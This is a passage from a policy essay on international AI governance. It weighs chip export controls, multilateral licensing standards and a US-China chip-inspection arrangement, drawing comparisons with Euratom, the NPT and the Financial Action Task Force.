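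Countries outside the agreement could also undermine it. A company refused a licence at home could rent chips in a country that had no licensing. The United States and China could try to prevent this by controlling chip exports, but they would need help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which make the chips, their components or the equipment used to manufacture them. They would find it hard to ask for that help without giving those governments a say in the rules.

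These are good reasons to negotiate the licensing standards among many countries from the start. Such standards would have more legitimacy, and governments that helped write them would be more willing to put them into law. Negotiators would also have some common ground to build on, since *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the twenty governments it covers regulate the same four functions in similar terms.

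They differ on almost everything else, including which models the rules cover. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 describe the model or the kind of content it produces. Only the European Union and South Korea define it by a property of the model itself and add a numerical threshold. A common licence for models above a certain amount of training compute would therefore fit easily into the laws of only those two of the twenty jurisdictions.

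Negotiating with everyone would also be slow. Trager and colleagues want governments to agree on the structure of their organisation within six months of a summit, which seems very optimistic. Euratom's members took nine years after the NPT opened for signature to bring their safeguards agreement with the IAEA into force. Even a working system of audits takes time to change what countries do. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, found that 36 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2012 and 76 per cent in 2022.

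The better course is for the United States and China to start by inspecting chips, which needs only two governments, while a larger group works on the licensing standards. Trager and colleagues also suggest letting a small group begin alongside wider talks, and think its existence might encourage the others to agree.

The United States and China would need to commit to the wider system before they grew comfortable with their own arrangement, as Argentina and Brazil did in their declaration of November 1990. A US-China agreement could likewise set a date for admitting observers from other countries and publishing the inspection methods.
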